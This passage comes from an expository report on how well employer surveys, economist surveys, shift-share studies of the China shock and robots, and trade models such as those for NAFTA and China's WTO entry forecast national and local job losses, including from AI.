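
Readers also cannot use the profiles to divide the 78 million by country. The Forum calculates that figure by applying one growth rate per role to the number of employees worldwide, so it contains no national forecasts.

Outsourced jobs are even harder to see, because respondents describe only roles within their own organisations. If the bank cancels its customer service contract with a Manila provider, its own workforce doesn't shrink, so it has no loss to report. The bank knows the most about the future of these jobs, but the survey doesn't ask it about them. The provider would report the loss only if it took part in the survey and expected the cancellation.

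The 2025 survey asked companies whether they planned to move significant parts of their workforce abroad or closer to home. Those that expected trade restrictions to transform their business were 50% more likely than the average employer to plan to bring work closer to home. This is a useful warning for supplier countries, but it is based on the share of companies with such plans and doesn't show how many jobs would move or which countries would lose them.

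### Asking economists instead

Karger and colleagues surveyed people who study the whole economy and asked questions whose answers can eventually be checked against official statistics. Between October 2025 and February 2026, they collected forecasts from 69 economists, 52 AI industry and policy experts, 38 "superforecasters" with a record of accurate prediction, and 401 members of the public. The survey took about eight hours on average, and experts received $100 an hour, but only 147 of the 4,866 invited completed it. The researchers reweighted the economists' answers by experience and continent to make them more representative of the people invited.

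The economists also gave ranges for US labour-force participation in 2030. When the researchers pooled these, the middle 80% of the distribution ran from 56.9% to 65.2%. The median economist expected a fall of 1.6 percentage points, which is small compared with that range. The Forum's figure of 78 million has no comparable range.

The economists' median forecast for 2050 was 55.0% if AI progress is rapid and 59.2% if it is slow. Karger and colleagues multiply the 4.2-point difference by about 270 million adults, which gives roughly 11 million people, and round this down to 10 million jobs lost to AI. They caution that a world with rapid AI progress would probably differ in other ways too. Experts disagreed about the long run mostly because they had different views of what very capable AI would do to the economy, and less because they had different views of how fast AI will improve. Even a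 perfect forecast of AI progress would therefore leave most of their disagreement about jobs unresolved.

All these forecasts are for the United States as a whole. The researchers broke some of them down by sector or occupation, but not by state or region, and did not ask for equivalent forecasts for other countries. In their rapid scenario, AI surpasses all customer service agents and costs no more than a person. If American firms used it to replace agents in both Ohio and Manila, the U.S. participation rate could reflect only the job losses in Ohio. It would not reflect all of those, because people who lose a job and look for another still count as participating.

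This survey is much better than the Forum's for finding out who forecasts well, and Karger and colleagues plan to compare the groups' accuracy over time. But it is no better for identifying which places will lose jobs.

### Why losses can come before new jobs

Both kinds of survey choose a date and ask for the position then. The answer may depend heavily on the date if jobs disappear quickly and new ones take years to arrive. Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *AI and the Two Margins of Work*, argue that this is the usual pattern. (Both work at micro1, a company that recruits people to help train AI models, and they count that kind of work among the new jobs AI creates.)

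To explain this, they first compare two uses of the same AI system. A software company with existing customers and a queue of support requests can use AI to cut the time spent on each request almost immediately. An entrepreneur can use AI to write a new product just as quickly, but still has to test the product, win approvals and find customers before hiring anyone. In the meantime, the entrepreneur's own work often doesn't appear in payroll statistics.

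Job data from the years when computers spread give some support to this account. Between 1982 and 1998, new American firms added an average of 2.78 million jobs a year, while existing firms lost a net average of almost a million. By 1998, firms that first hired in 1978 or later had 42% of all payroll jobs. A survey of large companies in 1982 would have missed the firms that later supplied all the net job growth, so the Forum's method could easily underestimate job creation.

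The evidence that automation caused this sequence is weaker. Esposito and Zhang compared 84 industries by their exposure to automation patents. By 1982, industries one standard deviation more exposed had a job shortfall at existing firms equal to about 5% of the industry's 1978 employment, and extra jobs at new firms offset less than one percentage point of it. By 1998, the shortfall was about 9 points and the extra employment at new firms about 6. The early shortfall is statistically clear, but both 1998 estimates are imprecise. The standard error for new firms, about 7 points, is larger than the estimate, so the later recovery may not be real.

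In Esposito and Zhang's simulation, if AI's efficiency gains spread over seven years, paid hours fall to 0.23% below their starting level after almost four years, recover after about seven, and are 0.32% higher after 15. A correct forecast would therefore show a net loss at five years but a net gain at 15. If the same efficiency gain arrived all at once, paid hours would immediately fall by 4.6%. These figures depend on assumptions about how quickly firms expand and how people respond to higher incomes. When Esposito and Zhang assume that people take more of their gains as leisure, hours are still below their starting level after 15 years.

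Delays in recording jobs make the pattern look worse. If work in new businesses takes an average of one to three years to appear in payroll statistics, the measured low point in the seven-year case is 0.6% to 1.0% instead of 0.23%, and the measured recovery comes after 8 to 12 years. An official who checked a forecast in its fifth year could overestimate the damage several times over.

So far, American industry data show neither the losses nor the gains. Through the first quarter of 2026, existing workplaces in industries more exposed to language models did slightly worse than others, but the difference was well within the margin of error, and new workplaces in those industries did not add more jobs. Esposito and Zhang acknowledge that the data would look the same at this stage whether the technology is spreading slowly or has no effect at all. They expect losses to appear first in the hiring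 of new entrants to exposed occupations, where Brynjolfsson and colleagues found them.

The simulation has a single national economy, so it cannot show whether the new jobs appear where the old ones disappeared. Esposito and Zhang cite mixed evidence on this. Jeffrey Lin found that new kinds of work concentrate in dense places with skilled workforces, while Jan Bena and colleagues found that the recent rise in AI-related start-ups extends beyond the usual venture-capital hubs. If Lin's pattern holds for AI, a town that loses its call centre could be short of jobs long after the national total has recovered.

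## Measuring local job losses after the China shock

Employer surveys are a poor guide to which places will lose jobs. Better evidence comes from studies of the surge of Chinese imports into the United States, often called the China shock. Economists compared American areas that had different industries when the surge began. These studies measure the past, and the first appeared only after most of the losses had happened. But they show how much a national total can hide, and the latest show that a local total can hide losers too.

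### Why economists expected the losses to spread thinly

China opened to foreign trade and investment after 1992 and joined the World Trade Organization in 2001. Autor, Dorn and Hanson (2021) report in *On the Persistence of the China Shock* that China's share of the world's manufacturing exports rose from 3.1% in 1991 to 17.6% in 2015. The surge ended around 2010, and from then until 2018 China's manufacturing exports grew slightly more slowly than the rest of the world's.

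*The China Syndrome* (Autor, Dorn and Hanson, 2013) reports that US imports from China rose from $26 billion in 1991 to $330 billion in 2007. US exports to China also grew, but only from about $10 billion to $57 billion. Over roughly the same period, the share of working-age Americans with a manufacturing job fell from 12.6% to 8.4%.

Most economists had expected trade with poorer countries to do little damage to any one place. If a furniture factory in North Carolina closes and its workers can easily change industry or move, they will compete for jobs with similar workers all over the country, and all their wages will fall a little. A furniture worker in Hickory would be hardly worse off than a shop assistant in Houston. Economists also expected exporting regions to hire, because a country that buys more from abroad normally sells more abroad too.

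Few workers moved, and the United States ran a large trade deficit throughout the 2000s, so export industries didn't grow enough to make up for the losses. Past experience had also been reassuring, because low-income countries supplied only 9% of US manufacturing imports in 1991. By 2007 they supplied 28%, and China accounted for nearly all of the increase.

### The shift-share formula

Autor and colleagues calculated how much Chinese competition each of 722 commuting zones faced. They took the growth in Chinese imports in each industry and divided it among the zones, in proportion to how many of the industry's American workers each zone had at the start. Then they added up each zone's portions and divided by its total number of workers:

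exposure of zone i = Σⱼ (Lᵢⱼ / Lⱼ) × (ΔMⱼ / Lᵢ)

Lᵢⱼ is the number of workers in industry j in zone i, Lⱼ is the number in that industry nationwide, Lᵢ is the total number of workers in the zone, and ΔMⱼ is the growth in US imports from China in industry j. Economists call this a shift-share design because it combines a place's starting share of each industry with the national shift in that industry.

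Two hypothetical towns each have 10,000 workers, 3,000 of them in factories. The furniture industry has 200,000 workers nationwide, and imports of Chinese furniture grow by $2 billion. Food processing has a million workers, and imports of Chinese food products grow by $1 billion.

| | Furniture town | Food town |
|---|---|---|
| Furniture workers | 2,000 (1% of US total) | 0 |
| Food-processing workers | 1,000 (0.1% of US total) | 3,000 (0.3% of US total) |
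| Share of furniture imports | $20 million | $0 |
| Share of food imports | $1 million | $3 million |
| Exposure per worker | $2,100 | $300 |

The furniture town is seven times as exposed, although both towns have 30% of their jobs in manufacturing. In the real data, a zone's manufacturing share explained less than a quarter of the variation in exposure, and most of the rest depended on which industries it had. Autor and colleagues adjusted for the manufacturing share, so they were in effect comparing places with equally large manufacturing sectors that made different things.

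### Separating Chinese supply from American demand

Imports can also rise for reasons that are good for American workers. If Americans want more mobile phones, electronics imports and employment at American electronics firms may both rise, and a simple comparison will understate the harm from Chinese competition. Autor and colleagues therefore wanted to isolate the import growth that came from Chinese factories becoming more competitive.

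To do this, they used an instrument, a variable that is related to the suspected cause but should affect the outcome only through that cause. Their instrument was the growth of Chinese exports to eight other rich countries: Australia, Denmark, Finland, Germany, Japan, New Zealand, Spain and Switzerland. If sales of Chinese furniture rose in Denmark and Japan as well as in the United States, the cause was probably a change in China rather than in American tastes. The instrument also used each zone's mix of industries from ten years earlier, in case firms had already cut jobs because they expected Chinese competition.

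Without the instrument, each extra $1,000 of imports per worker goes with a fall in manufacturing employment of 0.17% of the working-age population, compared with 0.60% when the instrument is used. About a quarter of the gap seems to come from errors in measuring local employment, and the rest from American demand.

### The losses up to 2007

The 0.60% estimate covers 1990 to 2007, with the effect measured over a decade. In the example above, exposure differs by $1,800 per worker, so manufacturing employment should fall by about 1.1 percentage points more in the furniture town than in the food town, or about 160 jobs if each town has 15,000 working-age adults. The estimate doesn't give the loss in either town on its own, because comparing places cannot reveal an effect that hits all of them equally (the "missing intercept").

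Other local employers did not hire enough people to make up for the lost manufacturing jobs. Autor and colleagues estimate that an extra $1,000 of imports per worker lowered the share of working-age adults with any job by 0.77 percentage points, which is more than the loss in manufacturing alone. Only about a quarter of this fall appeared as unemployment. The rest came from more people neither working nor looking for work, so the local unemployment rate reflected only a small part of the fall in employment.

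The effect was larger for adults who had never attended college (1.11 points) than for those who had (0.42 points). Wages fell by about 0.8% outside manufacturing, where former factory workers competed for jobs and local customers had less to spend. Average wages in manufacturing did not measurably change, possibly because the least productive workers lost their jobs first. The number of working-age people in the exposed zones didn't measurably change either.

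Government help mostly came through programmes designed for other purposes. The United States has a scheme, Trade Adjustment Assistance, for people who lose their jobs because of trade. But in exposed areas, disability insurance payments rose more than thirty times as much as payments from that scheme.

To estimate a national total from local differences, Autor and colleagues had to assume that the exposed zones' job losses were losses for the country, not jobs that moved to other zones. On that assumption, Chinese imports explain 44% of the fall in the share of working-age Americans with manufacturing jobs between 1990 and 2007. The researchers also gave a more cautious figure of 21%, or 1.53 million manufacturing jobs, because they estimated that changes in Chinese supply accounted for only about half of the variation in import growth. The cautious figure is the better one to quote, though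 it depends on the same assumption.

### The losses up to 2019

When *The China Syndrome* came out, it was too early to tell whether the exposed areas would recover. In the 2021 follow-up, Autor and colleagues tracked them until 2019, nine years after the surge levelled off. They measured exposure slightly differently. For each industry, they divided the growth in Chinese imports by the size of the US market for its goods, then weighted the result by the industry's share of local jobs.

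They estimate that import competition between 2000 and 2012 lowered manufacturing employment by 1.54% of the working-age population, which is 55% of the observed fall. Of this loss, 86% became a fall in the share of working-age people with any job, so relative to that population, very few of the lost factory jobs were replaced. The 55% and 86% figures are midpoints between two data sources. Counts of jobs give 59% and 97%, while household surveys give 51% and 74%.

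The 55%, like the 44% for the earlier period, includes all of the growth in Chinese imports. If Chinese supply again caused only about half of that growth, the right figure would be closer to a quarter.

Nationally, the ratio of jobs to working-age people rose by 0.19 percentage points between 2001 and 2019, so a 2001 forecast of no change would have been almost exactly right for the country. But the hardest-hit places had much in common. Of the 38 zones with the largest predicted losses, 33 had more than a quarter of their jobs in manufacturing in 2000, and 33 had a working-age population that was less than 20% graduates. Losses persisted in zones with few graduates, while zones with many graduates eventually more than made up for them. A good forecast of local losses would therefore have needed data on education as well as industries.

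Cheaper imports helped consumers everywhere, and the follow-up cites models in which the United States as a whole gained slightly from trade with China. But *The China Shock and Its Enduring Effects*, a summary of the follow-up by SCCEI, a Stanford research centre, puts the share of Americans who lost real income at 6.3%, even after counting lower prices.

### Places recovered, but with different workers

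All the studies so far compared places, so they couldn't show whether the people who lost their jobs were the ones who later found work. Autor, Dorn and colleagues (2025), in *Places versus People*, followed individual workers by linking payroll records from 43 states to census and tax data. They report results for a zone whose exposure was one standard deviation above the average:

| Difference from a zone with average exposure | 2010 | 2019 |
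|---|---|---|
| Manufacturing jobs (% of working-age population in 2000) | −0.8 | −1.4 |
| Other jobs (% of working-age population in 2000) | +0.5 | +3.5 |
| All jobs (% of working-age population in 2000) | −0.3 | +2.1 |
| Employment rate (percentage points) | −1.4 | −1.0 |

By 2019, the exposed places had gained more jobs than other places, but a smaller share of their residents had jobs because their populations had grown. Suppose two towns each start with 100,000 working-age adults and 75,000 jobs. One stays the same, while the exposed town grows to 104,200 working-age adults and 77,100 jobs. The exposed town then has 2,100 more jobs than the other, but its employment rate is 74% instead of 75%.

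Almost all of the rebound came from people who had been under 18 in 2000 and immigrants taking their first recorded job in the United States. More than half of the gross job gains were in health and education, and most of the rest were in shops, restaurants and hotels. Women accounted for about three-quarters of the net increase in employment. The new jobs paid less than the ones they replaced. Jobs in the bottom third of the national earnings distribution made up 62% of the net gain, and jobs in the top third made up 6%.

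Few of the new jobs went to former factory workers. Their moves into other local industries account for about 14% of the fall in manufacturing employment and only 6% of the growth in other jobs. These workers also became less likely to take a job in another zone, and migration into the exposed zones fell even more than migration out of them. Autor and colleagues suggest several reasons people stayed, including family ties, a lack of money to move, cheaper local housing, and trouble in many of the places they might have moved to. Their data can't show which mattered most.

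In 2010, the original manufacturing workers in more exposed zones had an employment rate almost a percentage point lower than that of similar workers in less exposed zones. Most of this gap had closed by 2019, but their pay did not recover in the same way. Those who had started in the bottom or middle third of earners were less likely to reach the top third, and those in the middle were more likely to fall to the bottom third.

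More than half of the fall in manufacturing employment came from young people who never entered the industry. A count of layoffs would have missed much of this change, as it would have in the AI-exposed occupations that Brynjolfsson and colleagues studied.

The rebound in total jobs is less certain than the fall in the employment rate because it depends on population growth in the exposed zones. *Places versus People* estimates that their working-age population grew by about 5% more than elsewhere, or 3% after adjusting for earlier population trends. The 2021 follow-up, which adjusted for more local characteristics, found no such growth. If anything, its estimates suggest that these populations shrank slightly, especially among people aged 25 to 39. Both studies found that the share of residents in work was still lower in 2019.

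The rebound may also have depended on American public spending. Autor and colleagues suggest that as former factory workers grew old in the same towns, their state pensions and public health insurance brought in outside money that paid for local healthcare jobs. They have not tested this. If they are right, a place with less generous pensions and health insurance could lose its main industry without a similar recovery.

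### Germany, where exports offset much of the loss

Like the United States, most large European economies saw fast growth in imports from China and modest growth in exports to it. Germany was an exception. Its imports of labour-intensive goods from China and its exports of cars and machine tools to China grew together. Autor and colleagues cite research by Wolfgang Dauth and colleagues, who found that German regions competing with Chinese imports lost jobs while export-oriented regions gained them. As a result, Germany's overall manufacturing losses were smaller than America's.

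Measuring only imports would have overestimated the damage to Germany as a whole, but the German total doesn't show that some regions lost. German workers in industries that competed with Chinese imports also had slower earnings growth than comparable workers elsewhere in the economy, according to later work by Dauth and colleagues that Autor and colleagues cite.

In Japan, areas that specialised in industries with large increases in Chinese imports gained jobs. Many of these imports were parts and materials that Japanese firms used in their own products, and exports were also growing. The same exposure score can be associated with job losses in one country and gains in another, depending on whether local firms compete with the imports or use them.

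### The same design applied to robots

Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo applied this design to automation in *Robots and Jobs* (2020). They replaced import growth with the growth in industrial robots per worker in each industry, again weighted by each commuting zone's starting mix of industries. They used robot adoption in the same European industries to separate advances in robotics from changes in American demand.

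They found that one more robot per thousand workers lowers the share of Americans with jobs by about 0.2 percentage points and wages by about 0.42%. These national estimates rely on a model of how regions trade with each other. Simply comparing more and less exposed zones gives an employment effect about twice as large. As with Chinese imports, local effects are easier to establish than national ones.

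Autor and colleagues report little correlation between a zone's exposure to Chinese imports and its exposure to technology that replaces routine work. A government that had used a map of the China shock to target aid for automation would therefore have sent much of it to the wrong towns.

The robot study is the closest precedent for measuring AI's local effects in this way, but its method may not work well for AI. Industrial robots are concentrated in a few manufacturing industries, especially car making, so some zones were far more exposed than others. Office software can spread to nearly every industry and city at once. Comparing places detects less when their exposure is more similar, even if the total effect is large.

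### Objections to shift-share designs

To test whether Chinese imports were just a symptom of industries already in decline, Autor and colleagues checked whether imports after 1990 could "predict" job losses in earlier decades. In the 1970s, the zones that would later face the most Chinese competition did better than others in manufacturing employment. In the 1980s they did slightly worse, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance. So the exposed zones' troubles seem to have started when the imports did.

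Another possibility is that automation was shrinking labour-intensive industries in all rich countries, and that China filled the gap. The instrument would not solve this problem, because Chinese exports to Denmark and Japan would rise for the same reason. Autor and colleagues accept that they can't rule this out entirely. But they point out that productivity in Chinese manufacturing grew by about 8% a year between 1998 and 2007, roughly twice the American rate, and that China gained ground on other low-income exporters, which automation in rich countries would not by itself explain. They also adjusted for how much routine work each zone had, and the estimate hardly changed.

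Demand could also have risen in several rich countries at once, for instance during the housing booms of the 2000s. When Autor and colleagues left out steel, flat glass and cement, the estimated effect fell only slightly, from 0.60 to 0.57. No one group of industries was driving the result, since the estimate rose to 0.68 without computers and fell to 0.51 without clothing, footwear and textiles, the industries that China dominated most.

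Econometricians have also debated when a shift-share estimate measures cause and effect. Paul Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues treat the starting mix of industries in each place as if it were random. That is hard to believe for the China shock, because furniture towns differed from software towns in many ways that affected their later growth. Kirill Borusyak and colleagues showed that the design can also work if the industry shocks are as good as random, even when the local mixes are not. Autor and colleagues rely on this second approach in their follow-up. It requires that China's gains in hundreds of industries were unrelated to other changes affecting employment in the places that specialised in them.

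The usual statistics can also make the results look too precise. Two furniture towns on opposite sides of the country face the same shock and probably share the furniture industry's other problems, so they are not two independent pieces of evidence. Rodrigo Adão and colleagues developed a correction. Autor and colleagues report that such refinements do not change their main conclusions about regional employment.

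A factory closure in one zone can also hurt suppliers in the next, in which case comparing the two zones will understate the loss. The follow-up added a measure of the competition facing other zones, giving more weight to large and nearby ones. The estimated spillover effects were small and imprecise, and the main results stayed about the same.

These replies make it very likely that Chinese competition caused lasting job losses in the exposed areas, but they offer much less support for any particular estimate of how much of the national decline it caused.

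### Could anyone have used this method in time?

Autor, Dorn and Hanson released *The China Syndrome* as a working paper in 2012. Its data ended in 2007, and the surge in Chinese imports had levelled off around 2010. Evidence that the new jobs had mostly gone to people other than those who lost work came in 2025, 24 years after China joined the World Trade Organization.

Forecasting with the formula in 2000 would have required each zone's mix of industries, the future growth of Chinese imports in each industry, and the effect of those imports on employment. Only the industry mix was in the official statistics. History was a bad guide to the employment effect, because research cited in the follow-up found that Japan's export boom of 1975 to 1985 had no detectable effect on local employment rates in the United States. The areas exposed to the earlier booms in Japan and its neighbours had been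 richer and better educated than those about to face Chinese competition.

Still, economists could have had much of the answer before 2012. The zones most exposed in the 1990s were generally the most exposed after 2000 as well, and the effect of imports was fairly stable. In a basic version of the calculation, Autor and colleagues found that an extra $1,000 of imports per worker lowered manufacturing employment by 0.89 percentage points in the 1990s and 0.72 points in 2000–2007. An economist who did the 1990s calculation in the early 2000s could therefore have identified many of the places that were about to lose jobs, and estimated roughly how much manufacturing employment would fall for each extra $1,000. But no one could have predicted the size of the second wave from those data. In the median zone, Chinese imports per worker grew more than twice as fast after 2000 as before.

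Anyone who applies the formula to future losses, for example in cities that depend on outsourcing, has to replace recorded import growth with a guess about how much work each industry will lose, and use an effect size estimated from an earlier shock.

Even an accurate exposure ranking can mispredict how a particular place will fare. Among the 40 largest commuting zones, San Jose and Providence were the most exposed to Chinese imports both before and after 2000. San Jose's exposure came largely from computer hardware. But the zone also contains Silicon Valley, and its growth in well-paid jobs outside manufacturing was so unusual that *Places versus People* excludes San Jose from its analysis. A government that allocated retraining money by exposure alone would have put one of the country's richest labour markets near the top of its list.

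## Economic models that simulate trade shocks

A shift-share study can measure local losses only after they have happened. Governments want to know what a trade deal will do before they sign it, so they often use a general equilibrium model, a simulated economy in which prices, wages and employment in all markets adjust to one another. Economists used such models to forecast the effects of NAFTA, the 1994 trade agreement between the United States, Canada and Mexico, and of China's entry to the World Trade Organization (WTO) in 2001. Enough time has passed to compare both sets of forecasts with what happened.

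### From a tariff cut to a forecast

The US International Trade Commission's *Assessment of the Economic Effects on the United States of China's Accession* (1999) is a good example of the method. The US Trade Representative had asked the commission, a federal agency that analyses trade policy, how China's entry would affect the American economy.

The commission's staff began with accounts for the world economy in 1998, divided into 14 countries or groups of countries and 40 industries. The accounts covered what each industry produced, bought from other industries and sold abroad. In the model, the staff then cut China's tariffs to the levels China had offered in April 1999, and calculated the new prices and wages at which supply equalled demand in every market.

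When China cuts its tariffs in the model, Chinese firms buy more foreign goods. They switch only partly, because the model treats goods from different countries as imperfect substitutes. Chinese industries that lose protection shrink, and their workers move to industries such as clothing and electronics, which then export more. American clothing factories lose sales as a result, even though the United States has not changed its own tariffs.

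The forecast is the difference between two versions of 1998, one with the tariff cuts and one without. It leaves out every other reason Chinese exports might grow, and the commission warned that it was not a projection of the future.

It also depends heavily on assumptions. In the simplest version, the tariff cuts raised American GDP by $0.3 billion. The gain rose to $1.7 billion when the staff also assumed that imported machinery would make Chinese industry more productive and that higher incomes would lead to more investment.

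### How assumptions about workers hide the losers

The most important assumptions for finding losers are about what workers do when demand for their labour falls. Another invented country has 100,000 workers in an eastern region that makes clothes and 900,000 in the west. Cheap imports cut the demand for eastern workers by a fifth. Firms hire about 1% more workers for every 1% fall in wages.

| Assumption | Eastern wages | Western wages | Jobs lost nationally |
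|---|---|---|---|
| Workers move freely and wages adjust until everyone has a job | −2% | −2% | 0 |
| Workers stay put and wages adjust until everyone has a job | −20% | 0% | 0 |
| Workers stay put and wages cannot fall | 0% | 0% | 20,000 |

The shock is the same in every row. In the first, about 18,000 workers move west and wages fall equally in both regions. In the second, the whole loss falls on the east, but only through wages. Unemployment appears only in the third. (The example ignores the benefit of cheaper clothes, which in a full model can outweigh the fall in national wages.)

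The U.S. International Trade Commission made assumptions close to those in the first row. It held the size of the labour force constant and let workers change industries "relatively easily and without cost". It also modelled the United States as a single region, so its results could not show differences between parts of the country.

These choices are defensible for estimating how a tariff cut affects national income in the long run, and the commission stated that its results did not reflect the short run. But the absence of regional losers in those results is an assumption rather than a finding.

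The commission's table of national effects covers GDP, trade and wages, but not total employment, although the Trade Representative had asked for it. Because the model assumes a fixed labour force and full employment, the estimated change in total employment would have been zero regardless of the trade shock.

### What the NAFTA models predicted

*Capturing NAFTA's Impact With Applied General Equilibrium Models* (Kehoe and Kehoe, 1994) summarised the results of four modelling teams. It reported that Mexico would gain most, with an increase in economic welfare worth 2 to 5% of GDP. The United States would gain about 0.1% and Canada would have no noticeable gain.

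In a 2005 evaluation, Timothy Kehoe compared the predictions of three of the most prominent NAFTA models with what had happened. He found that the models had badly underestimated how much trade within North America would grow and had been poor at predicting which industries would be most affected. Much of the new trade was in goods that the three countries had barely traded before. A model that scales existing trade up or down has trouble producing that kind of growth, because even a large percentage increase in a tiny amount of trade adds very little.

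The trade forecasts did badly, but that doesn't show that the forecast of a 0.1% gain for the United States was wrong. That forecast is harder to check because nobody can observe what American incomes would have been without NAFTA, and an effect that small would be indistinguishable from the economy's ordinary fluctuations.

The average also hid local losses. Shushanik Hakobyan and John McLaren found in 2016 that wages had grown much more slowly for American blue-collar workers in the industries and places most exposed to Mexican competition. Service workers in those places also fell behind, although their jobs did not compete with imports. Jiwon Choi and colleagues later found large and lasting employment losses in counties that had depended on vulnerable industries in 1990, compared with other counties. A national gain of 0.1% is compatible with these losses, so even a perfect forecast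 of the total would not have revealed them.

### The official forecast for China

The U.S. International Trade Commission predicted that China's tariff cuts would raise American exports to China by 10.1% and imports from China by 6.9%. American GDP would rise by less than 0.05%, and wages would change by less than that too. The largest effects were in particular industries:

| US industry | Predicted change in output |
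|---|---|
| Cotton | +2.4% |
| Vegetable oils | +1.5% |
| Electronic equipment | −0.1% |
| Textiles | −0.5% |
| Other manufactures | −1.0% |
| Clothing | −1.2% |
| Footwear and leather | −1.9% |

The commission used a second version of its model to study the end of import quotas on textiles and clothing, due in January 2005. It predicted that China's share of American clothing imports would rise by about 18 percentage points, to more than 30% by 2010, and that US GDP would be $1.9 billion higher in 2006. It expected American textile and clothing workers to lose jobs, mostly after the quotas ended, but did not publish the numbers. Its data overstated American textile and clothing production and did not fully capture the work that had already moved to Mexico and the Caribbean.

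The American textile industry commissioned its own forecast from the consultants Nathan Associates. According to Textile World, this forecast, like the official one, put China's future share of American clothing imports above 30%, but it also projected a loss of more than 150,000 jobs in textiles, clothing and their suppliers. The industry was campaigning against the deal and had a reason to want a large number. Still, the two studies largely agreed about trade, so the lack of a jobs figure in the official forecast was not a sign that job losses would be small.

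The commission got its ranking of industries partly right. It put clothing, footwear and textiles among the main losers, and China came to dominate those industries most. But it predicted almost no change for electronics, which includes the computer hardware behind San Jose's high exposure.

The commission's 6.9% estimate is harder to judge against the actual import surge because it covered only the effect of China's tariff cuts. American imports from China more than tripled between 1999 and 2007, after adjusting for inflation. Most of that surge probably came from rising productivity in Chinese factories, much of which would have happened anyway. The commission gave a reasonable answer to a narrow question, but its estimate was too limited to predict the future of American manufacturing.

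The agreement also came with permanent normal trade relations, which ended Congress's annual review of trade with China. If the risk of losing access to American customers had discouraged firms from building factories in China, removing that risk would have increased U.S. imports from China, an effect that a model of Chinese tariffs could not include.

### A forecast with losses in every state

The Economic Policy Institute, a Washington research group that opposed the deal, published a state-by-state forecast in May 2000. *China and the States* predicted that the deal would eliminate 872,091 American jobs between 1999 and 2010, with net losses in every state.

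This was not a general equilibrium forecast, though it borrowed its trade figures from one. The institute took the commission's estimates of export and import growth and applied them every year for 11 years. (It used 6.4% for imports, although the commission's table gives 6.9%.) Exports to China were $13.1 billion in 1999 and imports were $81.8 billion, so:

extra exports = 13.1 × (1.101¹¹ − 1) ≈ $24.7 billion

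extra imports = 81.8 × (1.064¹¹ − 1) ≈ $80.0 billion

The institute then converted trade values into job numbers using a government table that shows how many workers each industry needs, directly and through its suppliers, to produce a given value of goods. On average, a billion dollars of exports supported 11,200 jobs and a billion dollars of imports displaced 14,300. These averages give roughly 276,000 jobs gained and 1.14 million lost, close to the published totals.

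However, the commission had estimated a one-off change, not an annual growth rate. If exports rise by 10.1% and imports by 6.9% just once, the institute's own conversion rates give a net loss of about 66,000 jobs. More than nine-tenths of the 872,091 figure therefore comes from repeating the change every year.

The institute defended this by pointing out that the commission had ignored how fast trade was already growing. Imports from China had risen 202% in the previous seven years, so annual growth of 6.4% was a slowdown. That defence has held up well. Imports rose far faster than the institute assumed, and its figure of 742,201 lost manufacturing jobs no longer looks excessive beside *The China Syndrome*'s cautious estimate of 1.53 million for 1990 to 2007. But the institute was wrong to attribute all of that growth to the deal.

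To divide the losses among states, the institute gave each state a portion of every industry's losses, according to its share of the industry's workers. This is the same idea as the shift-share formula, 12 years before Autor, Dorn and Hanson applied it to commuting zones. The institute drew attention to the states with the largest totals, but dividing by the population in the 2000 census gives a different order:

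| State | Predicted net job loss | Loss per 1,000 residents |
|---|---|---|
| California | 84,294 | 2.5 |
| New York | 58,699 | 3.1 |
| Texas | 50,409 | 2.4 |
| North Carolina | 47,151 | 5.9 |
| Tennessee | 38,098 | 6.7 |
| Indiana | 30,324 | 5.0 |
| Kansas | 2,573 | 1.0 |

A federal official who had used the last column in 2000 would have paid more attention to North Carolina and Tennessee than to California. That would have been sensible, since the furniture town of Hickory is in North Carolina. But the official would not have found Hickory from state figures, which average its factories with the universities and research firms around Raleigh.

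The claim that every state would lose jobs is weaker evidence than it seems, because the method predicted net losses in every broad sector, which made almost any state's total negative. It counted each job that imports displaced but did not allow for displaced workers finding other jobs or shoppers spending what they saved on cheaper goods. It also could not have shown the eventual recovery of places with many graduates.

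The Clinton administration made the opposite mistake in April 2000, when it published state-by-state reports promising that the deal would bring new export and employment opportunities to all 50 states. According to the Economic Policy Institute, the reports ignored imports and did not estimate the number of jobs for any state. Members of Congress could therefore choose between this forecast of gains in every state and another that predicted losses in all of them.

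The Cato Institute's *Economic Policy Institute Publishes Flawed China Job Loss Estimates* objected at the time that the forecast treated every Chinese import as a replacement for American production. This is a good objection, because the U.S. International Trade Commission had noted that many labour-intensive goods now coming from China had previously come from Taiwan and South Korea. A Chinese shoe that replaces a Korean one does not put an American shoemaker out of work. The objection probably mattered less over time, as Chinese competition spread well beyond goods that Americans already imported.

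In a later count for the institute, *Costly Trade With China*, Scott (2007) put the jobs displaced between 1997 and 2006 at 2,166,000, again with net losses in every state. *Growing U.S. trade deficit with China cost 2.7 million jobs* (Augusta Free Press) reported a further institute count of 2.7 million for 2001 to 2011. Both counts convert the trade deficit into jobs, so they confirm that the deficit grew much more than the institute had forecast, but they are not independent evidence of how many people lost work, or where.

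### The missing intercept

A model with one region gives a national total but no places. A shift-share study has the opposite problem, the missing intercept. The name comes from the constant term in an equation such as:

change in a region's employment rate = a + b × exposure

Comparing regions reveals b, the slope. It does not reveal a, the part of the shock's effect that is the same everywhere.

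Suppose a country has two regions, each with 5 million working-age adults. Import competition grows by $3,000 per worker in the first and $1,000 in the second. Economists compare them and find that imports lowered the employment rate by two percentage points more in the first region, so b is −1 point per $1,000. All of the following outcomes fit that finding:

| Nationwide effect (a) | More exposed region | Less exposed region | National change in jobs |
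|---|---|---|---|
| −1 point | −4 points | −2 points | −300,000 |
| 0 | −3 points | −1 point | −200,000 |
| +1 point | −2 points | 0 | −100,000 |
| +2 points | −1 point | +1 point | 0 |

The nationwide effect could be positive if cheaper imports leave households with more money to spend, or if a central bank cuts interest rates in response to the shock. It could be negative if laid-off workers stop buying cars and holidays from firms all over the country. Actual changes in regional employment can't isolate this effect, because recessions, ageing and much else also changed employment during the same years.

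Anyone who multiplies the slope by average exposure to get a national total assumes that a is zero. That may be roughly right, but the regional comparison provides no evidence for it. A government can still use the slope to decide where to send help first, because the more exposed region does worse in every row.

### Models with regions

To estimate the national effect and the regional effects together, economists have built general equilibrium models with many regions. Adão, Arkolakis and Esposito (2023), in *General Equilibrium Effects in Space*, write the outcome for each region as the sum of two parts:

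change in region i = (direct effect of its own exposure) + (sum of indirect effects from every other region's exposure)

Indirect effects, such as lost orders for suppliers in the next zone, make up the missing intercept. They can differ from place to place, so a single constant *a* would not capture them. Several hundred zones have hundreds of thousands of possible links between them, too many to estimate one by one, so economists have to derive the links from trade flows and a few assumptions about behaviour.

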